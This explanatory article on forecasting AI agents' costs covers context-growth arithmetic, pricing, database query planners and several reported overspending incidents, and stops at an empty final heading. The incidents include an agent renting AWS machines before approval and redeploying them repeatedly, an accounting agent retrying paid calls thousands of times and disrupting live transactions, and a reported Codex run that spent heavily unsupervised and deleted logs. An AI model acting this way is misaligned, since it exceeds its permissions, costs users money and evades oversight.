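# Estimating what an AI agent's action will cost before it acts

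## What an agent spends when it acts

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a command line and reading their results until it stops. At each step, the company that runs the model charges for input and output text, some tools have their own fees, the user waits, and the servers handling the agent's requests have less capacity for everyone else. Cost estimation for agents means predicting these amounts before the agent acts. Databases have long done something similar with a query planner, a component that estimates the cost of several ways to answer a query and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Agents usually start work without an estimate, and their users learn the price at the end. Researchers began to measure, mostly in 2026, whether a language model can forecast its own costs and whether a forecast can make it hold back or ask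 permission.

### The loop and its growing context

The software around the model sends it the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a reply. If the reply contains an instruction to run a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no such instruction, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A call is one round of sending text to the model and receiving its reply. The context is everything the model reads in a call, and a run is one attempt at a task, from start to stop.

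Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the loop in its documentation with a request to fix some failing tests. In the first call, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it writes a final message to the user. A larger request, such as reorganizing a whole module, can take dozens of tool calls.

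The model retains nothing between calls, as Anthropic notes in its guide to caching, so the software has to send the full context every time. By the fourth call in the example the model is rereading the test failures, both files and its own edit. This is why cost grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the context starts at L tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of billing) and each call adds g tokens of replies and tool results. The first call reads L tokens, the second L + g, the third L + 2g, and so on. Over K calls the total input is

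KL + gK(K − 1)/2.

With L = 10,000 and g = 4,000, ten calls use 280,000 input tokens and twenty calls use 960,000. Doubling the number of calls here multiplies the input by 3.4, and the factor approaches four with further doublings.

This growth is quadratic, meaning that the total rises with the square of the number of calls. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, call the growth of input tokens in coding agents exponential, but exponential growth would require each extra call to multiply the total by a fixed factor, whereas in the example the twentieth call adds about 10 percent to the running total and the hundredth about 2 percent. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic for the special case where the starting context is the same size as one turn's growth. It compares this with a context held at a fixed size W, where K calls read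 only KW tokens in total.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. When the context nears the model's maximum length, the software compacts it by summarizing the older history and continuing from the summary. The formula then holds for each stretch between compactions.

This arithmetic also applies to forecasts of a run. An agent that expects ten calls and needs twenty underestimates the number of calls by a factor of two and its input tokens by a factor of 3.4.

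### What the tokens cost

Providers charge the most for output tokens, because the model has to generate them one at a time. They charge less for input tokens, and much less for cached input tokens. If a call begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier processing of that text and charges the reduced rate for it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache for five minutes cost $5 per million tokens, and reading it back cost $0.20 per million.

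*Context Has a Price* (2026) gives the cost of a whole run as U + cC + pO, where U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of cached input and output tokens relative to uncached input tokens. For Opus 5.5, c is 0.05 and p is 5. The formula omits the surcharge for storing text in the cache, which on this price list makes a newly cached token cost 1.25 times as much as an ordinary input token.

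The table applies these prices to the example above, assuming that 500 of the 4,000 tokens added at each call are the model's output.

| Calls | Total input tokens | Bill without caching | Bill with caching | Share of cached reads in the bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280,000 | $1.22 | $0.38 | 12% |
| 20 | 960,000 | $4.04 | $0.80 | 22% |
| 40 | 3,520,000 | $14.48 | $1.90 | 35% |
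| 100 | 20,800,000 | $84.20 | $7.11 | 57% |

Caching makes an agent's run cost much less and slows the growth of that cost, but the cost of cached reads still grows quadratically and dominates as the run gets longer. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) examines two collections of recorded agent runs that show this pattern. As contexts lengthened, cached reads rose from 13 to 53 percent of the cost in one collection and from 30 to 73 percent in the other.

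The steady growth of g tokens per call is a simplification. Bai and colleagues traced one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 call by call and found that the cost of cached reads rose smoothly, while the spikes came from single actions that brought in new text, such as opening a file or running tests. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that a token added at one turn is billed again at every later turn. Anthropic puts a typical research paper in PDF form at about 125,000 tokens. If the agent in the example fetches one after its fifth call and makes twenty calls in all, the paper adds 1.9 million input tokens and about $0.98, more than the rest of the run combined. A forecaster would have to predict whether the agent will open the paper, and how early.

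Cost also depends on timing, because the cache expires after five minutes without use. At the twentieth call, the context holds 86,000 tokens, and the input costs less than $0.04 if the cache is still live. After a six-minute wait for a test suite, the same input costs $0.43. Even deleting text can raise the bill, because a change near the beginning of the context forces the provider to process everything after it again. If the software cut 10,000 stale tokens from the start of that context, the agent would need about 180 more calls to recover the expense.

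### Computation, money, time and load

Tokens are only part of what an agent consumes. The footprint of an action is everything it uses up: computation, money, time and load. Computation is the processor work of running the model and anything the model starts. Money is whatever appears on a bill, and time is how long the user waits. Load is the capacity an action takes from systems that other people also use, such as places in a queue or connections to a database. Load is the easiest of the four to overlook because it often has no price.

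Forecasting an agent's use of one resource, such as tokens, is not enough to predict its use of others, such as time or local processing. *AgentCgroup* (2026) studied agents running on a GLM model and a Claude Haiku model, whose typical tasks lasted between five and eleven minutes. The model's reasoning took 40 to 45 percent of that time, starting the agent and its container (an isolated environment for running programs) took 31 to 48 percent, and running tools took the rest. Even a perfect token forecast would therefore have left more than half of the wait unexplained. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found a similar gap between time and local computation. Agents that searched the web spent most of their time waiting for remote servers and kept the local processor only 14 percent busy on average, compared with 86 percent for agents that answered questions from documents stored on the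 machine.

An agent's internal cost is what its own model calls use, chiefly tokens. Its external cost is what its actions use outside the model, such as fees, rented machines or stock. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and treats external cost as several quantities, each with its own ceiling. In its simulated warehouse, an agent has to stay within limits on money, time and storage space, and the three interact: more stock can bring in more revenue but takes up storage space. *BAGEN*'s internal measure counts only the new tokens at each turn, while Bai and colleagues also count all the tokens the model rereads, so token forecasts in the two studies measure different quantities.

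Starting a cloud job is an everyday action that illustrates all of this. Suppose an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol has a context of 50,000 tokens, nearly all of it cached. It writes a 300-token command that starts ten rented containers, each with 16 GB of memory, to process a set of files for an hour. Each container costs $0.48 per 20-minute session, according to OpenAI's September 2026 price list.

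| Footprint | Internal cost: one model call | External cost: ten containers for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 50,000 tokens read, 300 written | ten container-hours |
| Money | about $0.013 | $14.40 |
| Time | a few seconds | one hour |
| Load | one request to the provider's servers | ten machines from a shared pool, plus the strain on whatever storage holds the files |

The decision costs about a cent but commits roughly a thousand times as much money, so a forecast that counts only tokens would miss nearly all of the cost. Waiting for the job can also use more tokens. If the agent checks on it once a minute, it makes sixty more calls and rereads at least three million tokens, which costs about $0.60.

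### Forecasts, meters and limits

People discussing how to control an agent's spending often confuse three tools. A forecast is an advance estimate of how much an action or task will use. A meter records use as it happens and gives the total afterwards. A limit is a maximum that software outside the agent enforces, whatever the agent has forecast.

Anthropic's tools include a forecast, a meter, and limits. Before sending a request, a developer can use a counting service to estimate how many input tokens it contains. This forecast covers only the input of a single call whose text already exists; the hard part is predicting how many calls will follow. Every reply includes a usage record, which serves as the meter. The developer can also cap the number of turns or the dollars spent.

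A dollar cap still depends on how the software measures spending. The software can calculate the price of a reply only after it arrives, so spending can pass the cap by the cost of one reply, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. It also measures spending from token usage, so the rented containers in the last example would not count toward the cap if the agent had started them from a command line.

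A limit can also stop an agent when its task is nearly done. With a limit of two turns, the agent in the test-fixing example would have stopped just before the edit, and its user would have paid for two calls without getting a repair. A good forecast could have shown beforehand that two turns were too few.

### How to judge a forecast

Forecasts can be good in one respect and useless in another, so researchers score them in several ways. The forecasts below are invented and given in thousands of tokens. For each task, the agent gives a single estimate of the tokens it will use and an interval that it is 80 percent confident will contain the actual number.

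| Task | Forecast | Interval | Actual use | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70–300 | 280 | yes |
| B | 150 | 100–250 | 400 | no |
| C | 200 | 150–350 | 620 | no |
| D | 300 | 200–500 | 850 | no |
| E | 400 | 300–700 | 1,200 | no |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between forecast and actual use is above 0.99, and the forecasts rank the five tasks in the right order. But every forecast is too low, by an average of 440,000 tokens. Correlation does not measure this kind of consistent error in one direction, which is called bias. If the agent divided all its forecasts by ten, the correlation would not change. Bai and colleagues therefore report correlation and bias separately, and in their tests of coding agents the forecasts did poorly on both.

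How much a bias matters depends on how the forecast is used. Forecasts only need to rank two tasks correctly to show which is cheaper, but the amounts must also be accurate if a user is asked to approve a sum. The bias in the table is easy to correct because each task used about three times its forecast. Multiplying every forecast by three brings all five within 13 percent of the actual figures. A single multiplier would not work if the bias varied widely from task to task.

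Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true cost, here one in five. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so intervals given with 80 percent confidence should have about 80 percent coverage over many tasks. Five tasks are a small sample, but the shortfall is too large to attribute to bad luck. If each interval independently had an 80 percent chance of containing the true cost, the probability of at most one hit in five would be less than 1 percent.

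High coverage is easy to get with wide intervals, since an interval from zero to a billion tokens will nearly always contain the true cost. Lin and colleagues therefore score tightness as well. An interval that misses the true cost scores zero, and one that contains it scores 1 minus the interval's width divided by the true cost, with a floor of zero. The interval for task A is 230 wide and the true cost is 280, so it scores only 0.18, while an interval of 250–310 would have scored 0.79.

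The bias in the table would be most harmful if someone used the forecasts as limits. A cap set at the forecast would have stopped each of the five runs at well under half of the tokens it actually used.

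## Recorded cases of agents overspending

An agent overspends when it uses more than its user would have agreed to pay, so a large bill alone does not prove overspending. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), the software developer Scott Chacon spent about $15,000 and 45 billion tokens on a rewrite of Git, the version-control program, but he had set a budget and judged the result worth the money. In the cases below, the owner learned the sum only after the agent had spent it. A public price list would have made part of that spending easy to calculate in advance. Other parts depended on failures that nobody could have predicted, though counting the agent's attempts would have shown the cost building up.

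### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise running the technology of the Internet's backbone, mostly on small rented servers. On 9 May 2026, an agent using the account name JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators to register it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the agent's user wanted it to join DN42 and build an index of the network. The agent had until the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. The key gave it full access to the user's AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026).

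One rule did restrict the agent. It needed its user's permission to write code in shared repositories. The administrators told it to ask, it asked, and the user said yes. So the agent could reach a human that day and knew how to request approval, but no rule required it to do so before renting machines.

Later the same day the agent filed a formal request to join, which included a plan to probe DN42's whole address range every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. It chose five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 virtual processors, and added load balancers (which spread traffic over several machines) and some smaller services. It started the machines before the administrators had accepted the request, then repeatedly reminded the administrators that the idle machines were costing money by the hour. It also kept reapplying its CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS builds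 a whole set of machines and services, and each time AWS built another copy of the set.

About a day after the agent's first message, Amazon charged the user's card $6,531.30 and the user stopped the agent. The user complained to the administrators about the cost, asked them to accept the request anyway and promised a smaller agent with a restricted key. Someone claiming to be the same user then emailed DN42's members to ask for donations, and they refused. Amazon eventually cut the bill by 71 percent, to $1,894. The agent's requests are on public record, but the billing figures come from the user.

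The five machines would have cost at most $360 for a full day, less than 6 percent of that bill, since Amazon rents this type for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, depending on the region. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) attributes most of the rest to repeated deployments. It says that when one failed, the agent applied the template again and got a second set of machines alongside the first. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's user, so the article is a weak source for details, but InfoQ describes the same duplication.

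Even duplicated machines may not account for the whole bill. Between 90 and 136 of them would have had to run all day to produce it, and one DN42 member complained of 30 servers. If that count was right, the machines cost about $2,200 at most, and the rest presumably came from load balancers, other services and outgoing traffic, for which Amazon charges by the gigabyte. Lan Tian recounts that DN42's members also contributed to the bill. Once they understood what the agent intended, they set out to waste its tokens and AWS resources.

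Before it started the first machine, the agent could have used the price list to forecast a cost of $240 to $360 a day. That forecast is 18 to 27 times too low because it leaves out the copies, but it would still have startled a user who wanted an index of a hobby network. InfoQ cites community estimates that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job, so one day of the five machines cost as much as at least four years of the small server.

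Arithmetic would have exposed a worse problem. DN42's address range contains 2^120 addresses. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry about 150 million of the smallest packets each second, so probing just 2^64 addresses, the standard allotment for a single local network, would take

2^64 ÷ 150,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 3,900 years. The range holds 2^56 blocks of that size. No amount of money would have bought the hourly scan, and the $5 estimate must assume a search confined to addresses likely to be in use. Nothing in the calculation depends on facts the agent lacked.

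The user had no quick way to see the spending. InfoQ notes that AWS billing data can run up to 24 hours late and that budget alarms use the same delayed data, though a separate activity log records the start of a machine within minutes. The whole episode was shorter than the billing delay, so an alarm set at $50 might not have gone off until the agent had spent thousands.

### The accounting agent

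Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws on cases that Google's security business saw in the field. One case, which Churchill (2026) retells in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, involves an unnamed global financial-services provider. The company used an agent to sort out discrepancies in its accounts, and the agent could both read and change its billing databases.

The agent encountered a corrupted null value, a damaged marker for an empty field. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, which failed. The agent then tried to force a correction, failed, and tried again. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to outside software and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions, which was possible only because it had permission to write to the databases. Churchill does not say who noticed or whether the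 provider forgave any of the bill.

The two totals work out to an average of about $3.30 per call and more than four calls a second. That is too fast for a single loop that waits for a large model to answer before each step, which suggests that either many copies of the loop were running at once or most of the calls went to some other paid service. The price is also high for a model call, since $3.30 buys more than 800,000 uncached input tokens at the Opus 5.5 rates given earlier. An estimate that counted only the agent's own tokens might therefore have missed most of the bill, as in the example of the rented containers.

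Nobody could have forecast the $50,000 cost before the first call. The price per call was presumably known, but the number of calls depended on a damaged record the agent had not yet seen, and on the agent retrying until something worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the expected number of attempts is 1/s. If the tool cannot process the record at all, s is zero and the expected cost has no upper bound.

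The agent could have learned this within seconds, though. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate an unknown probability, puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1/(n + 2). If each paid call was one attempt, the chance after ten failures was about one in twelve, so the agent was in effect spending $40 for each record it could expect to repair. After a thousand failures, that figure was over $3,300 to fix a formatting error. Churchill imagines a cap that halts the agent at its two-hundredth call, which would have held the loss to about $670.

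### A thousand dollars in a weekend

Most overspending is probably more mundane. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, draws on an interview with Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio. Jenkins saw on his usage dashboard that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000, and he got no refund. He had set his account to buy another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran out. Many of his employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had exempted himself.

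No single action here was expensive. A run of 100 calls in the earlier example costs $7.11 with caching, so $1,000 would pay for about 140 such runs. Jenkins blames his choice of models, the agent's mistakes and his own habit of encouraging it down paths he later abandoned. Token prices were public, so he might have been able to forecast the cost of his next request roughly, but forecasting the weekend's total would have required predicting what he was going to ask for, which he did not yet know.

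He has since sent simpler work to cheaper models and installed a tool that makes the assistant answer in clipped sentences, which he estimates cuts token use by 70 percent. The tool probably cuts his bill by less than that. In the earlier example of a twenty-call run, cutting the model's output by 70 percent lowers the bill by just under a quarter, because most of the cost comes from text the model reads.

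### Size, repetition and multiplication

These cases involve two mistakes, and the DN42 agent made both. It chose machines far too large for the job, and it repeated a deployment without checking what was still running from the previous attempt. The repetition cost much more, although news reports focus on the oversized machines.

| Spending | Cause | Average rate | What was knowable beforehand |
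|---|---|---|---|
| DN42: the five planned machines | wrong choice of size | $10–15 an hour | the full hourly cost, from the price list |
| DN42: the rest of the bill | mainly a retry loop | about $260 an hour | the price of one copy, but not the number of copies |
| Accounting agent | retry loop | over $50,000 an hour | the price of one call, but not the number of calls |
| Jenkins's weekend | partly a wrong choice of size (costly models for simple work) | about $20 an hour | the price of a token, but not the total |

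A wrong choice of size is the easiest mistake for a forecast to catch, because the agent decides on the quantity before it pays. In a retry loop, the agent decides 15,000 times to make one more cheap-looking call, without ever deciding on a total. An estimate of the next call would have been accurate every time but would not have stopped the loop. The agent also needs a running total and some idea of what success is worth.

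A third cause is uncontrolled multiplication, in which an agent hands parts of its work to helper agents and the helpers do the same. If every agent starts b helpers, down to d levels, the number of runs is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

With ten helpers per agent, two levels of helpers make 111 runs and three make 1,111. At $0.80 a run, the cost of the twenty-call example, the third level raises the bill from $89 to $889. The top agent starts only ten helpers in either case, so to forecast the cost well, it would have to account for the decisions of agents it never deals with. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The most striking example is an unconfirmed report by Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, that a July 2026 run of OpenAI's Codex started 826 sub-tasks at an estimated cost of $78,000.

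The speed of the spending determines whether a human can step in in time. At Jenkins's rate, checking the dashboard every few hours is enough. At the accounting agent's rate, a person who took ten minutes to respond to an alarm would have lost more than $8,000. Slow spending can also be dangerous, because it can go unnoticed. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a coding project with Claude and failed to notice for nearly five months. That averages about $12,000 a day, which would alarm a small firm at once but apparently did not stand out in Amazon's accounts.

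### How common overspending is

Incidents like these show that agents can overspend and how it happens, but not how often. The DN42 case became famous because it was funny and unfolded in public, and Jenkins's weekend reached the press because he runs a company. A user whose agent spends $40 on a $4 task has little reason to tell anyone, and a bank has good reasons to keep its agents' overspending private. Nobody publishes the number of runs that ended at a reasonable price either, so there is no way to calculate a rate.

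Surveys offer some figures, but they measure how often AI projects go over budget rather than how often agents overspend. WitnessAI found that 68 percent of US companies had seen at least some AI initiatives go over budget in the past year, as Lichtenberg reports. About a third said this happened mostly or always. An initiative can go over budget even when its agents work as intended, because staff used it more than planned or because the budget was a guess. The research firm Gartner estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, so a company that based its budget on its experience with chatbots would overspend badly. WitnessAI also has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, since it sells software for controlling companies' use of AI.

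According to Cross's summary of an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a majority of enterprises running agents had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. More than a third involved direct financial loss, though the summary's wording leaves unclear whether that means a third of the affected enterprises or of the incidents. "Incident" is also a broad term. InfoQ, for example, discusses the DN42 bill together with a $14,000 charge that a three-person agency received after attackers stole its AWS keys and used them to run Claude models. No forecast by an agent would have prevented that theft.

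Percentages of companies are also a poor guide to the risk of an individual run. Suppose that half of all companies had at least one overspending run in a year, and that every run carried the same small, independent risk. That risk would be about one in 1,400 if each company made 1,000 runs, but one in 144,000 if each made 100,000. The survey result would be the same in both cases, despite the hundredfold difference in risk. Calculating a usable rate would require records of many ordinary runs, including both the cost the user expected and the actual cost.

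## How database query planners estimate cost

Since the 1970s, database software has estimated how much work a task will take before starting it, which makes it the obvious model for an agent that should do the same. A user's query, written in a language such as SQL, describes the data wanted but not how to find it. The query planner chooses how, often from thousands of methods that all give the same answer, though some take hundreds of times as long as others.

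### One query through the planner

*Using EXPLAIN*, a chapter in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, contains a query on two tables of 10,000 rows each. The query selects the rows in the first table that have a number below 100 in a certain column and pairs each with its matching row in the second table, an operation called a join.

The planner first lists the possible ways to read and join the tables. The database can read the first table from start to finish or use an index, a sorted list of values that gives the location of each row. It can then pair the selected rows with rows in the second table in three ways. A nested loop takes the selected rows one at a time and looks up each row's matches in the second table. A hash join puts the selected rows into a lookup table in memory, then reads the second table once and checks each of its rows against the lookup table. A merge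 join reads both tables side by side in sorted order.

Next, the planner estimates how many rows each step will yield, using statistics that the database has collected from a random sample of each table. PostgreSQL's *Row Estimation Examples* gives the arithmetic for the condition "below 1,000" on the same column. The statistics divide the column into ten ranges that hold equal numbers of rows. The first range ends at 993 and the second at 1,997, so the condition covers the whole of the first and 7/1,004 of the second. The estimated share of rows is

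(1 + 7/1,004) ÷ 10 = 0.1007,

or 1,007 rows, when the true number is 1,000. For "below 100" the estimate is 100 rows. Each has one partner in the second table, so the join should also yield 100.

The planner then converts pages (blocks of storage, typically 8 kB) and rows into a cost. PostgreSQL's *Query Planning* lists the default constants for this conversion.

| Operation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reading a page in sequence | 1.0 |
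| Reading a page out of sequence | 4.0 |
| Processing a row | 0.01 |
| Processing an index entry | 0.005 |
| Applying an operator, such as a comparison | 0.0025 |

The first table fills 345 pages. Reading all of it and checking the condition on every row costs

345 × 1.0 + 10,000 × 0.01 + 10,000 × 0.0025 = 470.

The index route has an estimated cost of 224.98. It reads far fewer pages than a sequential scan, but each page counts four times as much because it is read out of sequence. A hash join adds 445 for reading the second table and about 40 for the matching, for a total of 709.73. A nested loop would instead add about 7.90 for each of a hundred lookups, for a total of about 1,015, so the planner picks the hash join.

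If the condition is "below 10" instead, the manual shows the planner switching to a nested loop with a total cost of 118.50. Only the estimated number of rows has changed, not the constants. If the planner estimated 10 rows but 100 matched, it would choose the nested loop at a cost of about 1,015 instead of 710, which is 43 percent more. If all 10,000 rows matched, the loop would cost about 79,000, assuming the same cost per lookup, while a hash join would cost around 1,000.

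### Selinger's formula

This method comes from System R, an experimental database that IBM built in the 1970s. Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues (1979), in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System*, gave every plan the cost

cost = page fetches + W × (storage calls).

Page fetches are the predicted number of pages the plan reads from disk. Storage calls are the predicted number of rows the storage software returns, a rough measure of processor time. W is an adjustable weight between the two.

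Both inputs are predictions. When System R had no statistics, it used fixed guesses of one-tenth for the share of rows equal to a given value and one-third for the share greater than a given value. Selinger and colleagues say the one-third has no significance except that it is larger than one-tenth and smaller than one-half.

The order of the joins also affects the cost, and n tables can be joined in n! orders. Selinger and colleagues avoided checking most of these orders by using the fact that, once the database has joined some set of tables, the best way to add the next one does not depend on the order in which it joined the earlier ones. The planner needs to keep only the lowest-cost plan for each set of tables, or a few plans if the sort order of the result matters. Eight tables can be joined in 40,320 orders but have only 256 subsets, and System R could plan such a query in a few seconds.

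In preliminary tests, System R's cost estimates were often wrong in absolute terms, but the planner still chose the plan with the lowest actual cost in a large majority of cases. A planner only has to rank the plans correctly, so even the invented token forecasts in the first section would have been good enough, since they were all far too low but in the right order.

PostgreSQL's cost units are arbitrary, because multiplying all the cost constants by ten would not change which plan the planner chooses. The planner also leaves out costs that are the same for every plan, such as sending the results to the user. If the query changes data, it leaves out the work of making those changes too, even when that takes most of the time. A user who has to approve the amount an AI agent will spend needs an estimate that includes these costs.

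### How wrong the row counts are

Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) tested planners on real data in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*. The usual benchmarks of the time used artificial data with values spread evenly and independently, as planners assume. The researchers loaded the 21-table Internet Movie Database into PostgreSQL, a research system called HyPer and three unnamed commercial systems. They wrote 113 queries with 3 to 16 joins and compared each system's estimated row count with the true count for every intermediate result.

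They measured each error as a factor, so if the true count is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 are both wrong by a factor of ten. On single tables, the median estimate was almost exact in all five systems. Estimates were less accurate for joins. The table gives the share of estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Number of joins | PostgreSQL | Most accurate commercial system |
|---|---|---|
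| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

All five systems routinely made errors of a factor of 1,000 or more, and their estimates for queries with several joins were usually too low.

The main cause of these errors is that planners assume conditions are independent. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the earlier work, gives the example of a search for cars whose make is Honda and whose model is Accord. If 5 percent of a million cars are Hondas and 1 percent are Accords, a planner that multiplies the two shares estimates that 500 cars match. The true number is 10,000, because every Accord is a Honda, so the estimate is 20 times too low. According to the PostgreSQL manual, slow queries with this cause are common. Correlations between tables are even harder to account for. For example, actors born in Paris are more likely than others to appear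 in French films, but none of the five systems could detect that kind of correlation.

Each join takes the estimated output of the previous step as its input, so the errors multiply. If each of six joins makes the estimate three times too low, the final estimate is 729 times too low. Errors can also cancel. When Leis and colleagues replaced some of PostgreSQL's faulty statistics with exact ones, its underestimates got worse, because the faulty figures had been raising the estimates.

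To measure the harm from bad row estimates, the researchers compared the plans PostgreSQL chose using its own estimates with those it chose when given the true row counts. With its own estimates, about 36 percent of the queries took at least twice as long, and about 11 percent took at least ten times as long. Most of the worst cases used nested loops without an index, a method that saves very little time if the row estimate is right and is extremely slow if the estimate is far too low. PostgreSQL would choose it over a hash join even for an estimated advantage of one part in a million. After the researchers disabled this method and let the hash tables grow while a query ran, fewer than 4 percent of the queries took more than twice as long as they did with the true row counts, although the estimates were as bad as before.

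That result came from a database with few indexes. With more indexes, queries generally ran faster, but 40 percent of them now took twice as long as they would have with true row counts. A planner with more options has more chances to choose a slow plan because of a bad estimate. An agent with many tools probably has the same problem.

Errors in the cost formula mattered much less than errors in the row counts. PostgreSQL's formula has more than 4,000 lines of code, and given the true row counts it predicted running times with a median error of 38 percent. Leis and colleagues also tried a very simple formula that only counts rows. With true row counts, it produced plans that ran 34 percent faster than those from the standard formula. The standard formula was designed for disks, but all the test data fit in memory. *Still Asking* quotes Guy Lohman, who worked on IBM's planners for most of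 his career. In his experience, the cost formula adds an error of at most 30 percent, while the row counts can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The formula matters somewhat more when the data is on disk. In *Query optimization through the looking glass*, Leis, Radke and colleagues (2018) found that accurate row counts still matter most there, but that the difference between random and sequential reads is also important.

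A fixed correction would not make the estimates accurate, because planners err in different directions on different benchmarks. In their 2025 paper, Leis and colleagues report that planners underestimate on the film queries but overestimate on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark of queries generated by language models. Multiplying every estimate by ten to correct for the film queries would make the SQLStorm estimates worse.

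Learned estimators replace the assumption of independence with a model trained on the data or on past queries and their true row counts. Several independent studies found them more accurate than traditional methods on benchmarks such as the film queries. According to *Still Asking*, industry has not widely adopted them because they take a lot of computation to train and run, adapt poorly when the data changes, and fail in ways that are hard to predict. Users also rarely notice when a query gets faster but soon complain when one gets slower, so a better average is not enough to justify a change.

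### Refusing a query before it runs

Some databases can block a query if its estimated cost is too high. In SQL Server, an administrator can set a maximum estimated cost, according to Microsoft's *Configure the query governor cost limit (server configuration option)*. If a query's estimate is higher, the server cancels it before it starts. Microsoft's *MSSQLSERVER_8649* reproduces the error message, which includes both figures and an instruction to contact the administrator. The feature is off by default, according to Microsoft's *SET QUERY_GOVERNOR_COST_LIMIT (Transact-SQL)*.

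SQL Server expresses the estimate in seconds on one specific hardware configuration, and Microsoft advises treating it as a relative measure. The governor checks only the estimate, so with the limit at 300, a query estimated at 10 can start even if it then runs for an hour. The planners in the 2015 tests most often underestimated the size of queries with many joins, so some of the queries that use the most resources are also among the most likely to be allowed to run.

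Cost is easier to predict in BigQuery, Google's cloud database, because its on-demand pricing charges for the number of bytes a query reads. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes a validator that displays this number, such as 623.1 KiB, before the user runs the query. A program can get the same kind of estimate from a dry run, which checks the query without executing it. Google Cloud's *Dry run query* provides sample code.

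The user can also set a maximum number of bytes billed. Google Cloud's *Controlling your BigQuery costs* explains that BigQuery then estimates the bytes before running the query, and the query fails without a charge if the estimate is above the maximum. The sample error message includes both the current maximum, 1,000,000 bytes, and the minimum limit the query needs, 10,485,760 bytes, so the user can decide whether the query is worth that much.

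BigQuery can estimate the bytes well because they depend mainly on how much data the query has to read, and the database records the sizes of its tables. It does not have to predict how many rows will match. Similarly, in PostgreSQL's example, reading the whole table takes 345 pages whether the condition keeps 100 rows or 7,000. On clustered tables, where BigQuery can skip irrelevant blocks of data, its estimate is an upper bound, so it may reject a query that would have stayed under the maximum.

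| Figure | Unit | Prediction or bound |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's plan cost | arbitrary | prediction, for comparing plans |
| SQL Server's query cost | seconds on reference hardware | prediction |
| SQL Server's governor limit | same as above | bound on the prediction, not on the actual run |
| BigQuery's dry run | bytes | prediction, and an upper bound for clustered tables |
| BigQuery's maximum bytes billed | bytes | bound on the charge |

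### What an agent can borrow

An agent can use the dollar prices that model providers and cloud companies publish, which are better than a query planner's cost constants. According to PostgreSQL's manual, there is no well-defined method for finding the ideal values of its constants. The agent's equivalent of the row count is the number of calls it will make and the amount of text each will add to its context. If agents resemble databases in this respect, most of the error in their forecasts will come from those two numbers, and refining the price formula would do little good.

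Forecasts for agents could use records of past runs in place of a database's stored statistics, and researchers have begun to train forecasting models on such records. A simple version would be a table of the average and spread of the number of calls the agent needed for each kind of task. Multiplying the effects of separate factors can give a wrong estimate, as in the Honda example. If large repositories double the number of calls and failing tests triple it, a task with both may not need six times as many, because large repositories may tend to have more failing tests.

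Refusing to run a query when its estimated cost exceeds a limit is the database technique that applies most directly to AI agents, at least for actions with a listed price and a quantity that the agent sets in advance. Such a check, with a limit of $50 a day, would have stopped the DN42 agent from renting its five machines, but it would have stopped the accounting agent's retry loop only if the software had applied the limit to the running total.

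Forecasting adds overhead, but relative to the work being forecast, the overhead may be smaller for an agent than for a database. In one of the manual's examples, PostgreSQL spent 0.485 milliseconds planning a query that took 0.073 milliseconds to execute. Selinger and colleagues justified the overhead partly because System R could plan a query once and run it many times. An agent seldom repeats a task exactly, but its runs are expensive compared with a short forecast. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, writing a 300-token forecast would add about a cent to the twenty-call run that costs $0.80. The forecast costs more if the agent has to explore the task before it can make a useful estimate.

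### Where the comparison breaks down

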